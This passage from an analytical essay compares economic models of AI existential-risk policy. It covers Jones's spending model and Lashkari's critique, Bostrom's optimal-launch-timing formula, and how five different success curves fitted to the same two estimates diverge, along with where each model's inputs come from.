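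The March 2025 draft also seems to have a problem with units. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs each American about $134,000, but it lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at Jones's value of life. The mismatch arises because the model subtracts one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. With all ten years counted, even the first dollar isn't worth spending at the baseline values, and ξ would have to exceed about 0.8 to justify any spending. Jones's broader argument can still hold, because when he also counts one future generation, which triples the value of avoiding extinction, the corrected baseline gives about 3% of GDP a year.

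Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, commented on Jones's paper at a conference in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. In a back-of-the-envelope version of his argument, Jones supposes that 1% more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its size. Lashkari's slides put two question marks over that number. He noted that people knew what they were giving up and what they got for it during the pandemic, while the nature of an investment in AI safety is much less clear. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI, so it's hard to separate spending on safety from the choice of how much AI to build.

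Lashkari also asked about ambiguity aversion, which means planning for the worst of several probabilities when nobody knows which is right. This favors spending more if the size of the risk is the only thing in doubt. But if the planner also admits that spending might have no effect, the worst case for every budget is that the money achieves nothing, so the best plan under this rule is to spend nothing. The planner therefore still needs an estimate of how well the spending works.

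### Waiting for a safer launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models the choice of when to launch, rather than how much money to spend. He considers only the interests of people alive now. If AI could cure ageing, some of them would die of ordinary causes while waiting for it, but if it is launched early, the first system may kill everyone.

Bostrom assumes that the risk at launch falls by the same percentage every year. If it starts at p_0 and falls at a continuous rate r, it is p_0 × exp(−rt) after t years. People have a remaining life expectancy of 40 years before a successful launch and 1,400 years after it, which is roughly how long someone would live with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The best delay is then

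(1/r) × ln( p_0 × (m_0 + r) / (m_0 − m_1) )

where m_0 and m_1 are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in the outer brackets is 1 or less, the best plan is to launch at once.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
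| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is longest when the rate of safety progress is intermediate. When progress is very slow, waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents. Fast progress finishes the work soon, so a long delay isn't needed.

The formula also implies that, whenever waiting is worthwhile at all, the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to (m_0 − m_1)/(m_0 + r), whatever the starting risk was. That threshold is 69% if risk falls by 1% a year, 19% if it falls by 10% and 3% if it falls by 50%. A commenter in the forum thread *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is “acceptable”* worked out a case with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, and thought the result horrible: people would launch under the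 model while there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and anyone who cares about them would wait longer.

The yearly rates of safety progress are a grid of assumed values, and he says some may be unrealistically extreme. His death rates are much better supported because they come from population statistics. The result is also most fragile when safety progress is slow. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting future benefits by 3% a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best delay stays at 3.9 years.

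Bostrom's curve fits one of the older theories of difficulty, Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto model, in which every doubling of effort has the same chance of solving the problem. If effort grows by a steady percentage each year, the chance that the problem is still unsolved therefore falls by a steady percentage each year, as Bostrom assumes. With α at 0.5 and effort growing 25% a year, that chance falls by about 11% a year, and someone facing a 50% risk should wait about nine years before launching. If effort grew only 2% a year, as the number of mathematicians has, the chance would fall by 1% a year and the best plan would be to launch at once. Records of the field's growth could therefore help to choose Bostrom's rate, though α would still need a source.

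Bostrom doesn't think that progress would be constant. In a more detailed version, progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months after researchers have the finished system to study, fast for about a year, and slower for several more years, followed by a long tail of basic research. The best plan in many of his scenarios is to reach AGI without much delay and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. That result depends on the early burst of progress, which he argues for but has no measurements of.

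In another version, the developers don't know the starting risk and learn about it from tests. A system with a 20% risk passes a test 80% of the time, and a system with an 80% risk passes 20% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the risk is 20% rather than 80% by four, but it multiplies the odds that the risk is 10% rather than 20% by only about 1.1. Such tests can quickly rule out very risky systems, but they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

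The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens by advising readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and Bostrom concludes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

### The same two estimates on five curves

Suppose everyone agrees that one unit of effort gives a 10% chance of solving a problem in time and that two units give 15%. Each kind of curve can pass through both points:

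- A logarithmic curve adds 5 points with every doubling.
- Jones's saturating exponential has a ceiling of 20%, and each unit closes half of the remaining gap to it.
- Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve multiplies the odds of success by 1.59 with every unit, if one unit of effort buys one unit of preparedness.
- Dickens's log-normal curve has a median requirement of about 37 units.
- Bostrom's steady decline removes 5.6% of the remaining risk with every unit, if a unit of effort is a year of work.

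| Units of effort | Logarithmic | Saturating exponential | S-shaped | Log-normal | Steady decline in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 19% | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| 8 | 25% | 20% | 74% | 29% | 40% |
| 16 | 30% | 20% | 99% | 38% | 62% |

The first two estimates fix the parameters of every curve. Even when everyone agrees on those estimates, the chance of success at sixteen units ranges from 20% to 99%, depending on which curve is used.

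The spread in the table matters much more to a large funder than to a small donor. The second unit adds 5 points on every curve. The ninth unit adds 8 points on the S-shaped curve, 0.9 on the logarithmic one and 0.04 on the saturating one. A donor deciding whether to give a little more at the field's present size would reach a similar answer with any curve. A government considering an eightfold increase in the field's size would want to spend far more, or would see no point in continuing, depending on the curve.

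One more estimate between the first two would hardly help distinguish the five curves. At one and a half units of work, the chance of success is between 12.3% and 12.9% on all of them, and telling those two values apart by counting successes would take results from about 12,000 comparable problems. An estimate at eight units would separate the curves easily, but nobody has observed how often a field succeeds after doing eight times as much work as has been done on alignment so far.

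A model's other assumptions can matter as much as its choice of curve. The 99% figure at sixteen units assumes that preparedness rises in proportion to effort, while Cook and Corlouer assume that it rises with yearly spending to the power 0.3. If the units measure yearly spending sustained for the same number of years, adding that assumption and refitting the curve to the same two points lowers the figure to 60%.

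### Where the inputs come from

| Model | From records | From surveys or forecasts | Guessed or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer | Donors' wealth and its growth, past grants | Forecasts of AGI's arrival, as a reference point | Chance of success today, steepness of the curve, returns to research spending |
| Dickens | None given | Date of AGI | Research required and its spread |
| Jones | Value of a life, income and consumption per person | Extinction risk, which he then sets well below the surveys | Share of risk that money can remove, effectiveness of spending, years until the danger |
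| Bostrom | Death rates, people's aversion to health risks | None | Starting risk, yearly rate of safety progress |

The shape of the curve would be in the last column for every model. Cook and Corlouer use growth figures for how fast donors' money grows, not for how much research achieves. The slope is the parameter that growth studies could best inform, but all four models use a guess for it or leave it to the user. Davidson's AGI forecast is closer to those studies than any of the four models, because it used growth economics to decide what should count as one attempt.

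The modellers know this, and some of them have defended working with guesses. Dickens's intuition was that people who expect AGI soon should spend faster, but he had a hard time trusting it because the question involves compound investment returns and a shrinking chance that the world survives, and people are bad at reasoning about both. Doing the calculation showed him that his intuition wasn't simply a failure to understand exponential growth. He said the model isn't correct, but that "it might still be correct in the ways that matter". Lashkari praised Jones for a simple and transparent analysis, and urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

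Both remarks rest on the argument that an explicit guess is better than a hidden one. Funders who decline to write down a success curve still have to choose a budget, and that budget makes sense only under some beliefs about how much the money achieves. For example, donors were spending at most 3% a year, and in all nine of Cook and Corlouer's main scenarios they should spend more. A donor who wants to stay at 3% must think that some input is wrong, and can change the inputs to find out which one would justify that rate.

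The defence is weaker for the robustness checks. Cook later drew almost all the inputs at random and found that the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, but he kept the same equations. Jones's 10 million simulations all use the saturating exponential. These checks show how much the answer depends on the numbers in one curve, but choosing a different curve can change it further. Jones also found that 65% of simulations justify spending at least 1% of GDP. That figure is a share of his draws, not the probability that spending 1% is right, and it would change if he drew ξ differently.

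The explicit guesses are most useful for working out the direction of a change. Cook and Corlouer used different curves from Dickens, but both models imply that donors should spend faster when AGI is closer. With a median AGI date about a decade away, donors spend 5% of their capital a year in Dickens's model and between 25% and 35% in Cook and Corlouer's. Only Dickens's donors have a use for their money after AGI arrives, which probably explains much of the gap.
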